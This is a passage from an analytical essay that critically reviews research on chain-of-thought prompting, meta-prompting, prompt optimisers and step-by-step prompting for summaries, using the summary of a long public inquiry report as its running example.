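The compression argument is therefore too simple, though its conclusion may still be right. Only tests on actual summaries can show whether it is, preferably summaries of long documents whose parts conflict.

### Models that reason without being asked

In 2022, a model given a plain prompt usually answered without reasoning first. Reasoning models are trained to reason before answering, a change that *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes as a shift "from a prompting problem to a training problem". Asking such a model for a chain of thought may add little.

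Ariel and colleagues measured how much this affects experiments. They compared chain-of-thought with two kinds of direct answer in 36 models, and switched off any built-in reasoning mode in the main comparisons. For a "requested" answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a "forced" answer, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and on most benchmarks stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning steps.

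Many models wrote out their working even when told not to. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models, gave requested answers longer than 16 tokens to 79% of the questions from MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Chain-of-thought improved its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers but only 2.7 points over requested ones.

The 79% explains most of the difference. If the model already reasons in a share *w* of its requested answers, then only the remaining share can benefit from a request for steps:

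expected gain over requested answers = (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

= (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points

That is close to the measured 2.7. The formula was less accurate on GSM8K and did not work on HotpotQA, where a long answer may just be a long name. This problem probably affects much of the earlier research. Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answers.

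For a model that always reasons before it answers, *w* is effectively 1, so the formula predicts no gain from asking for steps. Ariel and colleagues did not add the instruction to models with built-in reasoning switched on, so they did not test this prediction.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three small models from 2024. Mathstral specializes in mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model that is strong at reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without special training for reasoning. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K.

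| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with worked examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The sentence added 14.1 points for Llama, which sometimes answered before working through the problem, but only 2.3 points for each of the other models. Worked examples made Mathstral much worse. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distracted it by making it imitate someone else's style and format. Their other results fit this explanation, because Mathstral scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own earlier solutions, about the same as with no examples.

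In one case, the scoring method affected the score more than the prompt did. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer marker and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer.

Developers' advice has changed along with the models. In an older guide, Anthropic recommended chain-of-thought for tasks a person would need to think through, including multi-step analysis and "writing complex documents". OpenAI advises against it for reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini. In *Reasoning best practices*, it says that an instruction to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes make results worse. OpenAI gives no measurements to support this, so it is best treated as the developer's experience rather than an experimental result.

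More recent advice is mostly about how much of the process to specify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired result and letting the model decide how to reach it, because detailed procedures carried over from older prompts can add noise or make answers mechanical. Anthropic gave similar advice for earlier Claude models with extended thinking, its name for built-in reasoning, after finding that they often did better when told to think deeply about a task than when given a list of steps. The prompting advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers matters such as initiative, writing style and delegation, but does not mention step-by-step prompts.

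Some instructions about the work are still useful to a reasoning model because they add information about what the official wants. One example is "Where chapters give different dates for the same event, work out which one the inquiry accepted." Without that instruction, a model could reason at length and still repeat the date from chapter 2. "Think step by step" only asks for reasoning that the model would do anyway, so a test of one kind of instruction is poor evidence about the other.

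Chain-of-thought may also matter when users turn off built-in reasoning to save time or money. GPT-6 Astra does not allow this, but OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*, OpenAI said that prompts could make that earlier model reason more carefully even with its reasoning setting at "none". An official who runs thousands of reports through a cheap model with reasoning off has more reason to try chain-of-thought than one who gives a single report to a flagship model.

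## Meta-prompting: three methods that share a name

An official who uses chain-of-thought writes one prompt and sends it in one request. Meta-prompting adds another layer, but researchers use the name for at least three different methods.

In conductor meta-prompting, one model call splits the task, instructs separate "expert" calls and combines their results. For the inquiry report, the conductor might assign one expert to write a timeline and another to check the dates. In prompt rewriting, a model writes or improves the prompt before anyone uses it for the task, so "Summarise this report in 300 words" might become half a page of instructions. In template meta-prompting, the prompt contains an abstract structure for a class of tasks instead of worked examples. The official might list what a summary of any inquiry should contain, such as the causes, the people who knew and the recommendations.

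These methods change different things and their costs differ greatly, so a result for one is poor evidence about the others.

### A conductor and its experts

Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*, described the conductor method and tested it on GPT-4. The same model acts as the conductor and as all the experts, and a short program passes text between them:

1. The program puts the user's question into a template with general instructions for the conductor. This text starts the history.
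2. The model reads the whole history and responds as the conductor.
3. If the response contains instructions for an expert, the program copies only those instructions into a new prompt and sends it to the model in a separate call. It adds the expert's response to the history and returns to step 2.
4. If the response contains a final answer instead, the program returns it to the user and stops.
5. If the response contains neither, the program adds an error message to the history and returns to step 2.

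The conductor gets the same general instructions for every task: consult one expert at a time, have an expert confirm the answer, and finish within about 15 rounds. On chess puzzles, for example, the conductor would ask an "Expert Chess Player" for a move and then an "Expert Chess Analyst" to check it. The analyst's prompt does not include the whole history, so the model can judge the move without rereading all the reasoning behind it. Suzgun and Kalai call this "fresh eyes" and think it helps because models tend to stick to their own mistakes.

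They compared the method with a plain prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt that used the sentence "Let's think step by step". In one version, the conductor could also ask an expert to write and run Python code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought | Conductor, no Python | Conductor with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a checkmate in one move | 36.4 | 32.8 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
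| Game of 24 (making 24 from four numbers) | 3.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 67.0 |
| Naming a shape from its drawing code | 56.8 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| School maths in several languages | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 84.0 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Programming puzzles | 31.1 | 36.3 | 32.7 | 45.8 |
| Writing a sonnet | 62.0 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| Sorting words | 80.4 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 99.6 |
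| Average | 54.8 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 72.9 |

With Python, the conductor beat chain-of-thought by an average of 13.8 points. But the chain-of-thought prompt had no access to Python, so the comparison mixes the effect of the conductor with the effect of running code. Without Python, the conductor did no better than chain-of-thought on the Game of 24, where both solved 11% of the puzzles.

Without Python, the conductor's average lead over chain-of-thought shrinks to 2.3 points, all of it from chess. On the other seven tasks, chain-of-thought averaged 62.9% and the conductor 62.0%.

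The experiment also tested multi-persona prompting, in which the model writes a discussion between several characters within one response, instead of making separate calls as the conductor does. It did badly at chess, scoring 17.2%, but averaged 63.5% on the other seven tasks, so there is little sign that separate calls helped outside chess.

Writing a sonnet is the task most like summarising, and the conductor beat chain-of-thought on it by 6.4 points without Python. The scoring checked only whether the sonnet followed a strict rhyme scheme and contained three given words, not how good the poem was. A second call that reviews a draft can catch a failed rhyme and could probably catch a summary that runs over 300 words, but it would also need the source to catch an unsupported claim.

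The conductor helped GPT-3.5 less consistently than GPT-4, and Suzgun and Kalai suggest that larger models may benefit more. If so, today's models could benefit more from the method. But a reasoning model may already check its own work before it answers, which would leave less for the experts to add.

### What the experts can see

None of the eight tasks used a long document. The version of GPT-4 in the experiment had a context window of about 32,000 tokens, so the inquiry report would not have fitted.

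A larger window solves only part of the problem, because an expert receives only what the conductor writes out for it. To have an expert check that managers first received a written warning in March 2019, a conductor with the whole report in its history still has to copy the relevant passages into its instructions. Suzgun and Kalai limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which is less than 2% of the report. Without that limit, the conductor could in principle copy out all 60,000 tokens, but it would have to repeat this for every expert, and developers usually pay more for output tokens than for input.

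The conductor would choose which excerpts the expert sees. If it copies the passage from chapter 2 that dates the warning to March but leaves out the consultant's January email in chapter 7, the expert will probably confirm the March date, because a fresh reading can't account for evidence that isn't in the prompt. Even on short puzzles, the conductor sometimes left out information the experts needed.

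The official could avoid this by changing the program so that it attaches the report to every call. Five expert calls require six conductor calls, because the conductor writes five sets of instructions and then a final answer. The total is:

document tokens read = (6 + 5) × 60,000 = 660,000

One chain-of-thought call reads 60,000. These figures exclude the instructions and responses, and they don't account for caching, which lets developers pay less for text a model has recently processed. Five experts is a reasonable guess, since the version with Python averaged from 3.3 rounds for sorting words to 6.1 for programming puzzles. The calls also run one after another, so the official would wait longer for the summary.

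Giving each expert only one chapter would use fewer tokens. Twenty experts would read 60,000 tokens in total, and the conductor would write the summary from their notes. However, no call would contain the whole report. The expert on chapter 2 would report a March warning, the expert on chapter 7 would report a January email, and the conductor could connect them only if both sets of notes included enough detail.

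The "summarise parts, then combine" strategy in Yuan and Zhang works similarly, and human raters did not find its summaries more faithful or complete than the plain prompt's. But those documents were much shorter than the inquiry report, so they were easier to summarise with a plain prompt.

### Having a model write the prompt

Prompt rewriting is much cheaper because the model that writes the prompt does not have to read the report. The official pays for one short extra call, then one call with the 60,000 tokens.

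OpenAI offers this through a "Generate" button in its Playground, a website for trying out its models. OpenAI's *Prompt generation* includes the full text of the instructions behind the button, which OpenAI calls a meta-prompt. The user enters a task description or an existing prompt, and the model returns a more detailed prompt. Among other things, the meta-prompt asks the model to:

- work out the task's goal, requirements and expected output
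- put reasoning steps before any conclusion
- keep the guidelines and examples that the user supplied
- add examples if they would help
- specify the output's length and format

OpenAI says these rules come from its own best practices and its experience with users. Given "Summarise this report in 300 words", the model might produce something like this invented prompt:

> Summarise the attached public inquiry report in 300 words for a general reader.
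>
> Steps: Identify the main findings of each chapter. Note the evidence for each finding. Select the most important findings, then write the summary.
>
> Output format: One paragraph of plain text, without headings.

Unlike the plain prompt, this one includes steps, which are a form of chain-of-thought, and a last line that sets the format. The phrase "for a general reader" also adds information about what the official wants. That information is wrong because the reader is a minister, but nothing in the model's input indicated that.

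The rule about reasoning makes prompt rewriting hard to compare with chain-of-thought, because a rewritten prompt that asks for intermediate steps is itself partly a chain-of-thought prompt. The rule also fits poorly with OpenAI's advice that reasoning models do not need to be told to think step by step.

OpenAI uses a slightly different meta-prompt to change an existing prompt. The model first writes a short review of whether the prompt asks for reasoning, whether the reasoning comes before the conclusion, and how specific the prompt is on a scale of 1 to 5. It then writes the new prompt, and the program removes the review. The review is chain-of-thought applied to writing the prompt rather than to the task.

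Anthropic has a similar tool for Claude. Anthropic's *Helper metaprompt (experimental)* recommends using the tool to get started or to produce several versions of a prompt to test. The second use is probably safer, because it does not assume that the model's first attempt is better than the official's own prompt.

### Better wording or extra requirements?

A notebook in OpenAI's Cookbook, a collection of example code, applies prompt rewriting to news summaries. OpenAI says in the introduction that it will use o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to improve a prompt for GPT-4o (reproduced in a proposed edit to the notebook, GitHub's *Add historical reference to early work on meta prompting*). The writer Cobus Greyling adapted the example, and alex (2025) published a Chinese version with the code in *元提示* ("Meta-prompting").

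The adapted version uses a random sample of 100 BBC news articles from August 2024. The original prompt is "Summarize this news article". A person then asks o1-preview to improve it so that it produces a more detailed summary with "the type of news, tags and sentiment analysis". GPT-4o-mini summarises every article with both prompts, and GPT-4o acts as the LLM judge, scoring each summary from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

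| Criterion | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Categorisation and context | The type of news, with suitable context |
| Keywords and tags | Relevant keywords or tags |
| Sentiment analysis | The article's overall sentiment, with an explanation |
| Clarity and structure | A clear, well-organised summary |
| Detail and completeness | A detailed account that includes the type of news, tags and sentiment |

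The article describes the rewritten prompt's summaries as clearly better and plots the average scores in a bar chart. But four of the five scoring criteria reward things that only the rewritten prompt requested, so even an excellent summary from the original prompt would lose marks for having no tags.

The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether o1-preview is good at wording prompts. The extra requirements came from the person, who had listed them in the request for a better prompt. A fairer comparison would add one sentence to the original prompt: "Include the type of news, tags and a sentiment analysis." If the rewritten prompt still scored higher, better wording would be a more plausible explanation. The judge should also score faithfulness, which is missing from the list.

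An improvement from extra requirements can still be useful. Yang and colleagues' work on underspecified prompts suggests that users often leave out things they care about, and a rewritten prompt may remind them. An official who sees "for a general reader" in the rewrite may realise that the prompt should mention the minister. But if the official doesn't read the new prompt carefully, the model's guesses become part of the task. With a 300-word limit, a sentence on the inquiry's "overall sentiment" would replace a finding.

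### Automatic optimisers

A single rewrite includes no test of whether the new prompt works better. Automatic optimisers test prompts on a set of sample tasks and use the scores to guide further changes.

*Meta Prompting*, a lesson from the online course provider DeepLearning.AI, shows a simple version. GPT-4o follows written instructions on test cases, and a program scores the results. The reasoning model o1 receives the scores and rewrites the instructions. After three rounds, the developer keeps the best version, which may be an early one.

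Several well-known optimisers use more elaborate versions of this loop:

- OPRO (2023) gives a model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a new prompt that would score higher.
- DSPy (2023) is a programming framework. The developer defines the inputs, the outputs and a way to score them, and the software searches for instructions and worked examples that raise the score.
- GEPA (2025) has a model read records of what went wrong and propose changes. It keeps prompts that do best on at least some of the test cases, even if their average score is lower, so that later versions can build on different strengths.

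A more recent method, *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026), divides a prompt into parts such as the instruction, the examples and the rationale. It uses errors to choose which part to change, and a model then suggests several edits to that part. Its instructions to the model warn against fitting the edits too closely to particular errors. Changing one part at a time also makes it easier for the official to tell whether an improvement came from a new requirement, an example or a request for reasoning.

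Optimising a prompt for long documents takes a lot of computation. Suppose the official collects ten earlier inquiry reports of 60,000 tokens each and tests 20 candidate prompts on all of them:

20 prompts × 10 reports × 60,000 tokens = 12 million tokens

That is 200 times what it takes to summarise the new report once. If an LLM judge also reads the source to check each summary's faithfulness, the total doubles to 24 million. A government department that summarises thousands of reports could spread this computation over all of them, but it would make no sense for a single briefing.

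The prompt might also need optimising again if the model changes. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* warns that even different snapshots within the same model family could produce different results.

The choice of score matters even more here than in an ordinary experiment, because the optimiser searches for whatever raises the score. If the score is ROUGE, the optimiser may just find a prompt that produces imitations of the reference summaries. G-Eval's faithfulness scores are nearly identical, so they would give it little basis for choosing between prompts. A prompt can also work well only on the ten sample reports, so the official would need to test the winner on reports not used in the search.

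### Templates in place of examples

*Meta Prompting for AI Systems* (Zhang, Yuan and Yao, 2023) uses "meta-prompt" to mean a structured prompt that sets out how to reason about a family of tasks and how to present the result, without worked examples. One template, for quadratic equations, tells the model to identify the coefficients, calculate the discriminant (which determines how many real solutions there are), apply the formula for each case and state the solutions. A few-shot prompt would instead show worked solutions to one or two particular equations.

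They describe the idea with category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the transformations between them. Suppose *f* changes the official's task from "summarise the findings" to "summarise the findings with dates", and *g* changes it again by also asking for chapter numbers. If M turns changes to a task into changes to its template, then M should satisfy:

M(*g* ∘ *f*) = M(*g*) ∘ M(*f*)

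The symbol ∘ means that the change written to its right happens first. On the left side of the equation, the official combines both changes to the task and then updates the template once. On the right side, the official adds a field for dates and then a field for chapter numbers. The equation requires both routes to give the same template. It is a rule for building templates consistently, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee correct answers.

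The experiments used Qwen base models with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They tested one template on GSM8K and another on the harder MATH problems. The templates beat the chain-of-thought results in all four comparisons. The smallest gain was on GSM8K with the smaller model, from 61.3% to 64.8%, and the largest was on MATH with the larger model, from 35.2% to 46.3%.

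The MATH template tells the model to begin with "Let's think step by step" and write out its reasoning, so the comparison is between two forms of chain-of-thought. The template also asks the model to put the final answer in a box and then repeat it in a fixed sentence, which may have made answers easier for the scoring program to find. Zhang and colleagues call the results a proof of concept. They used only one template per benchmark, so the results don't show how much a different wording would change the score.

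They also report that a system using one of their templates solved all 1,362 puzzles in a Game of 24 test, though they say this figure needs rechecking. The model wrote one Python program that solved the puzzles, so the high score depended on running code, as it did with Suzgun and Kalai's conductor.

The methods can also overlap. Zhang and colleagues had a model generate their maths templates, which is prompt rewriting. In the procedure they describe, the model proposes an edit, a program checks that it is valid, and the process repeats until the prompt stops changing or reaches a limit. Unlike an optimiser, this procedure does not test whether each new version gives better answers, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that repeated edits will improve the prompt.

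Templates have a clear practical advantage with long documents, because each worked example would add another whole report to the prompt. A template might take only 200 tokens:

> For each main finding, note what happened, when it happened, who knew, which chapter it appears in, and whether the inquiry was certain.
>
> Then write a 300-word summary that covers the causes, the managers' response and the recommendations.

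The certainty field might have prevented the false claim that the shortage killed two patients. But a fair test would put the same requirements in the plain prompt. A list of fields can also steer the model away from anything that doesn't fit them, such as a pattern across several findings.

A worked example could convey things that are hard to put into a template's fields, such as how much background a minister needs. Maths results are weak evidence of whether a template would convey them equally well, because a maths answer does not depend on who will read it.

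### A "meta-prompt" that forbids reasoning

Vats, Min and colleagues appear to compare chain-of-thought and meta-prompting directly in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave GPT-4o 28,000 short, computer-generated maths problems, 500 from each of 56 subtopics. The model answered 39.02% correctly with chain-of-thought and 28.83% with what they call a meta-prompt.

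That meta-prompt tells the model to solve the problem "internally" and return only the final answer. It then gives seven rules about format, such as writing "5" rather than "x = 5". This tests none of the three methods, because there are no expert calls, the study does not describe a model writing or improving the prompt, and the rules cover the form of the answer rather than the steps for reaching it. The experiment mainly compares answers with and without visible reasoning, although the chain-of-thought prompt also has a worked example.

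Smaller tests in the same study support this reading. On six subtopics, Vats and colleagues compared prompts that allowed no reasoning with prompts that encouraged full reasoning. With full reasoning, accuracy rose from 8% to 62% on converting numbers between bases and from 2% to 52% on simplifying square roots. This agrees with the earlier evidence that chain-of-thought helps with calculation.

Vats and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o has "format anxiety", because adding even simple format rules lowered its accuracy on base conversion from 64% to 8%. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote out its working without format rules and stopped when it had to give the answer in a set form. Ariel and colleagues found that many models reason in writing even when told not to, so GPT-4o may well do so when nothing in the prompt discourages it.

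Another problem with the main scores is that GPT-4o with chain-of-thought scored exactly 0% on 13 subtopics, including all four that ask for "True" or "False". One of these asks whether a number is prime. Guessing should get about half of such questions right, and the meta-prompt scored 52.2%. To get all 500 wrong, GPT-4o would have to identify the correct answer and give the opposite every time.

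Vats and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning may interfere with this kind of judgement. A fault in how the scoring program read the answers seems much more likely, though this is inferred from the published scores, not reported in the study. The answers in all 13 subtopics are true-or-false values, lists or algebraic expressions rather than single numbers. Where the answer is a number, chain-of-thought often did very well, with 95.8% on finding a digit by its place value and 91.2% on finding a coefficient in a polynomial. Two of the 13 subtopics also appeared in the smaller tests, where GPT-4o with full reasoning scored 76% on a sorting task and 50% on finding the formula behind a sequence.

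Such a fault would change the size of the result. On the other 43 subtopics, chain-of-thought scored 50.8% and the meta-prompt 28.3%, so the gap grows from about 10 points to more than 22. Removing only the subtopics where chain-of-thought scored zero favours chain-of-thought, so the larger gap isn't a corrected estimate. Still, the difference makes the published gap of 10.19 points unreliable, even as a measure of how much visible reasoning helped GPT-4o with maths.

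## Tests of step-by-step prompting on summarisation

Researchers have tested step-by-step prompts on summaries much less often than on maths, and mostly with documents far shorter than the inquiry report. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Yuan and Zhang (first posted December 2025, published July 2026) compared many strategies on one model and relied mainly on automatic scores. Liu and colleagues (June 2026) compared four prompts on five newer models and asked people to rate the summaries.

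### Early methods for news articles

The first attempts to adapt chain-of-thought to summaries date from 2023. SumCoT had a model answer questions about the entities, dates, events and outcome in a news article, then write a summary from its answers. Chain of Density, as Liu and colleagues describe it, had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite a summary to fit in more entities, such as people and places, without making it longer. Raters found the results comparable to human-written summaries.

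Keeping the length fixed was a good precaution because it stopped the method from doing better just by producing longer summaries. But a summary packed with names is harder to read, and Yuan and Zhang cite this work as evidence that stepwise prompting affects the balance between informativeness and readability. News articles are also an easy case because they are short. Those in one of Yuan and Zhang's datasets average 717 tokens, just over 1% of the length of the inquiry report.

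### Eight strategies on GPT-4.1

Yuan and Zhang ran every strategy once on each of their 800 documents. Three of their eight datasets have longer inputs: groups of news articles about the same event (2,098 tokens on average), passages from novels (3,524) and scientific papers (6,514). Even the papers are on average about a ninth as long as the inquiry report.

The table gives the average ROUGE score on those three datasets, where each score is the mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The last column gives the scores when the prompt also contained two worked examples.

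| Strategy | What it adds to the plain prompt | ROUGE, no examples | ROUGE, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Nothing | 19.42 | 20.95 |
| Chain-of-thought | A list of things to identify before writing | 18.40 | 21.33 |
| Questions first | The model writes questions about the document, answers them, then summarises | 20.15 | 20.41 |
| Extract, then summarise | The model copies out key sentences first | 19.74 | 20.06 |
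| Citations | The model cites one to three source sentences for each summary sentence | 19.06 | 19.69 |
| Plan first | The model decides on the audience, style and kinds of information to cover | 17.50 | 17.97 |
| Summarise parts, then combine | The model summarises each part, then merges the results | 18.44 | 18.16 |
| Best of three drafts | An LLM judge picks one of three summaries | 20.09 | 20.83 |
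| Iterative refinement | The model criticises and revises its own draft | 20.68 | 21.32 |

Without examples, iterative refinement scored 1.26 points above the plain prompt, and chain-of-thought scored 1.02 points below it. With two examples, both beat the plain prompt by less than 0.4 points. A lead that small could easily be noise, since Yuan and Zhang ran each configuration once and give no margins of error. Across all eight datasets, the plain prompt with two examples averaged 21.63, and iterative refinement averaged 21.58.

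Summary length probably explains much of the variation in ROUGE scores. On the scientific papers, the four strategies that scored highest without examples in the prompt (iterative refinement, best of three drafts, citations and extraction) also produced the four shortest sets of summaries, at 3.5% to 4.8% of the papers' length. The plain prompt's summaries were 6.5% of the papers' length, and the reference abstracts were about 3%. Iterative refinement scored 2.68 points higher than the plain prompt on these papers, but only 0.88 higher on the groups of news articles and 0.22 higher on the novels.

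Most of chain-of-thought's deficit came from the novels, where it scored 2.62 points below the plain prompt. Its summaries of novels were 14.8% as long as the source, compared with 8.7% for the plain prompt and about 8% for the references. With two examples in the prompt, the gap on novels almost disappeared. The examples may only have shown the model how long a summary should be, which the official could do by writing "in 300 words".

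Human ratings suggest that readers found the summaries with higher ROUGE scores little better overall. On the scientific papers, choosing the best of three drafts raised ROUGE from 20.97 to 23.12. The two PhD students who rated the summaries scored the chosen drafts higher than the plain prompt's summaries for conciseness (4.05 against 3.75) but lower for completeness (3.75 against 4.05). Averaged over completeness, conciseness and faithfulness, the chosen drafts scored 4.00 and the plain prompt's summaries 3.98.

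An example from the study shows how extra stages can damage a summary. A how-to article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks says that 2 to 3 inches is the best length for cooking, but that sticks for eating raw can be a little longer. The plain prompt's summary kept this distinction. The strategy that summarises parts and then combines them gave 2 to 3 inches as the length for all sticks, and the extraction strategy left out the final cutting step. An inquiry report is full of such conditions, and a sentence like "The managers should have told the regulator if the review confirmed the shortage" could lose its "if" clause in the same way.

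### Chain-of-thought without written steps

The chain-of-thought result has a more basic problem. In their printed prompt for news articles, Yuan and Zhang tell GPT-4.1 to identify the important entities, dates, events and outcomes "internally (do NOT output lists)", and then write only the final summary. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so this left it nowhere to write out any steps.

In this form, the prompt is closer to a checklist. It adds information about the task by listing what to look for, but it doesn't let the model write out partial results and use them later. The drop from 19.42 to 18.40 is therefore poor evidence about chain-of-thought in the usual sense.

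Several of the other strategies are better tests because the model writes intermediate text before the final summary. On the longer datasets, with no examples in the prompt, their ROUGE scores ranged from 17.50 for planning to 20.68 for iterative refinement, with the plain prompt in between. Writing intermediate text did not reliably help or hurt, and its content seems to have mattered more. A plan that guesses at an audience and a style can easily make the summary differ from the reference.

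The citation strategy is unusual because its output format puts the summary before the list of supporting sentences, so the model probably chose its evidence after it had finished writing. The citations might help the official check the summary, but they would come too late to improve it.

The automatic scores also conflict for the "questions first" strategy. On the groups of news articles, it had a higher ROUGE score than the plain prompt (20.72 against 19.79) and produced longer summaries. Yet G-Eval, the LLM judge, gave those summaries 1.93 out of 5 for completeness, against 4.94 for the plain prompt. It is hard to see how longer summaries could have missed so much and still overlapped more with the references. No human rated this strategy, so it is unclear which score is right.

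### Faithfulness scores in the wrong columns

Yuan and Zhang also report that strategies which make GPT-4.1 do extra work tend to raise scores against the reference summaries but lower faithfulness, while reasoning models do the opposite. Across the twelve set-ups, they found a correlation of −0.685 between average BERTScore and average AlignScore (p = 0.014).

The faithfulness scores behind this result contain errors that remain in the published version. Besides the duplicated scores for chain-of-thought, the scores for OpenAI's o1 with two examples are identical to those for chain-of-thought on three datasets.

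In the table of results without examples, the rows appear to follow two different column orders. Under the heading for novels, eight set-ups have AlignScores between 96 and 99, and the other four between 67 and 73. But according to the study's text, the summaries of scientific tables scored about 98 to 100 with every method. The figures make sense if those eight rows list the datasets alphabetically, which would put the scientific tables seventh, under the heading for novels.

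This would explain why SummaC and AlignScore seemed to rank summaries of scientific papers in opposite ways. The extraction strategy's scores of 46 on SummaC and 12 on AlignScore came from scientific papers, but the scores for the plain prompt, two other strategies and GPT-5 probably came from Reddit posts. In the inferred order, those four set-ups have SummaC scores of 40 to 49 on scientific papers, and the extraction strategy's 46 falls within that range.

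Their AlignScores on the papers, however, range from 6 to 92. Best of three drafts scored 6 and the plain prompt scored 83, even though the plain prompt produced all three drafts. The human raters scored the two almost equally for faithfulness on these papers, at 4.20 and 4.15, so AlignScore is probably measuring something other than unsupported claims.

The reported trade-off depends heavily on the scientific papers. The published averages, which are the same in any column order, give roughly the correlation that Yuan and Zhang report. But best of three drafts trails the plain prompt by 12 points on average AlignScore, and in the inferred column order, about 10 of those points come from the scientific papers. Without those papers, the twelve averages all lie between 66.7 and 70.6, and the correlation with BERTScore weakens to about −0.3, which could easily arise by chance with only twelve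 set-ups. This recalculation relies on a guess about the column order, so it can't replace the published result, but it is a good reason not to rely on the trade-off.

With the plain prompt, human raters scored GPT-5's summaries higher for faithfulness than GPT-4.1's. Of the three other strategies they rated, only extraction scored lower than the plain prompt. They did not rate chain-of-thought or iterative refinement, so the study leaves open whether either makes summaries less faithful.

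### Four prompts on five newer models

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on chain-of-thought because their models wrote the steps out. They took 24 documents from each of their five datasets, 120 in total, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 summarise them under four conditions:

- **Minimal prompt:** one sentence that asks for a summary.
- **Detailed prompt:** guidance for the type of document, along with quality criteria and a format.
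- **Chain-of-thought:** the detailed prompt, plus an instruction to list the three to five most important claims, find evidence for each, and write the summary from that list.
- **Self-correction:** the model writes a draft, then receives the source and the draft in a second call and revises the draft.

The researchers removed the list of claims, so the raters saw only the models' finished summaries and one by a human writer. The table shows how often the human summary beat the models' on each quality. A rate of 0.50 is a tie, and a lower rate is better for the models.

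| Quality | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Chain-of-thought | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Conciseness | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The detailed prompt improved the models' results on all four qualities by 0.04 to 0.08. Adding chain-of-thought raised informativeness by a further 0.05 and faithfulness by a further 0.03, but lowered conciseness by 0.05. The human summaries still won about two-thirds of the comparisons on informativeness and faithfulness.

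The first change, from the minimal prompt to the detailed one, mostly adds information. For four of the five datasets, the detailed prompt forbids the model to add anything missing from the source, a rule the minimal prompt lacks. Some of the gain in faithfulness may come from that one instruction. The official could add a similar sentence to the plain prompt without asking for intermediate steps.

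The second step is closer to a test of extra computation, although the instruction also tells the model to concentrate on a few claims and to look for evidence. Is a gain of 0.05 large enough to be real? The standard error measures how much a rate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with a different sample of documents. If each document counted as a single win or loss, the standard error for the detailed prompt's informativeness rate would be:

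√(0.71 × 0.29 / 120) ≈ 0.04

This is a cautious upper bound, because each document's result is an average over several models and raters, which should make it less variable. If two rates each have a standard error of 0.04 and come from separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them is:

√(0.04² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.06

The gain of 0.05 is smaller than that. Even the 0.09 difference between the minimal prompt and chain-of-thought is only about one and a half standard errors. But all four conditions used the same 120 documents, so a document that was hard to summarise under one prompt was probably hard under the others too. Comparing the scores document by document could remove much of that shared variation, and might show that the gain is real. Liu and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and their significance tests cover only the differences between human and model summaries.

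Comparing every summary with a human one is also an indirect way to compare prompts. If chain-of-thought adds an important finding to a model's summary but raters still prefer the human summary, the win rate doesn't change. Raters who saw the two model summaries side by side could have given the better one credit.

Length may have affected the results too. Chain-of-thought did better on informativeness and worse on conciseness, as one would expect if its summaries were simply longer. Yuan and Zhang's checklist prompt also scored worse on conciseness, and its summaries were longer. Its G-Eval conciseness score, averaged over eight datasets, fell from 4.57 to 4.06. Liu and colleagues do not report summary length for each prompt, so the extra information may have come from extra words, which the official's 300-word limit would not allow.

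The models' settings are another uncertainty. Liu and colleagues list the temperature and other decoding settings but no reasoning settings, so some models may have reasoned before answering under every prompt. That would reduce the apparent benefit of asking for steps. The researchers also limited outputs to 1,024 tokens. If this limit applied to the chain-of-thought condition, the list of claims and the summary had to share those tokens.

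Some of the documents were probably as long as the inquiry report. One dataset consists of Chinese web novels, which may exceed 100,000 characters according to the dataset's detailed prompt. However, the prompt results are averages over all five datasets, so they don't show whether chain-of-thought helped more with long inputs than with short ones.

A separate analysis suggests that summaries of long documents have more room for improvement. Liu and colleagues divided the research papers in one dataset into three equal groups by length and had LLM judges score the summaries from 1 to 5. The human summaries' lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 points in the shortest group to 0.54 in the longest, and their lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. Liu and colleagues didn't address whether a better prompt could close any of that gap.

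### Revising and merging drafts

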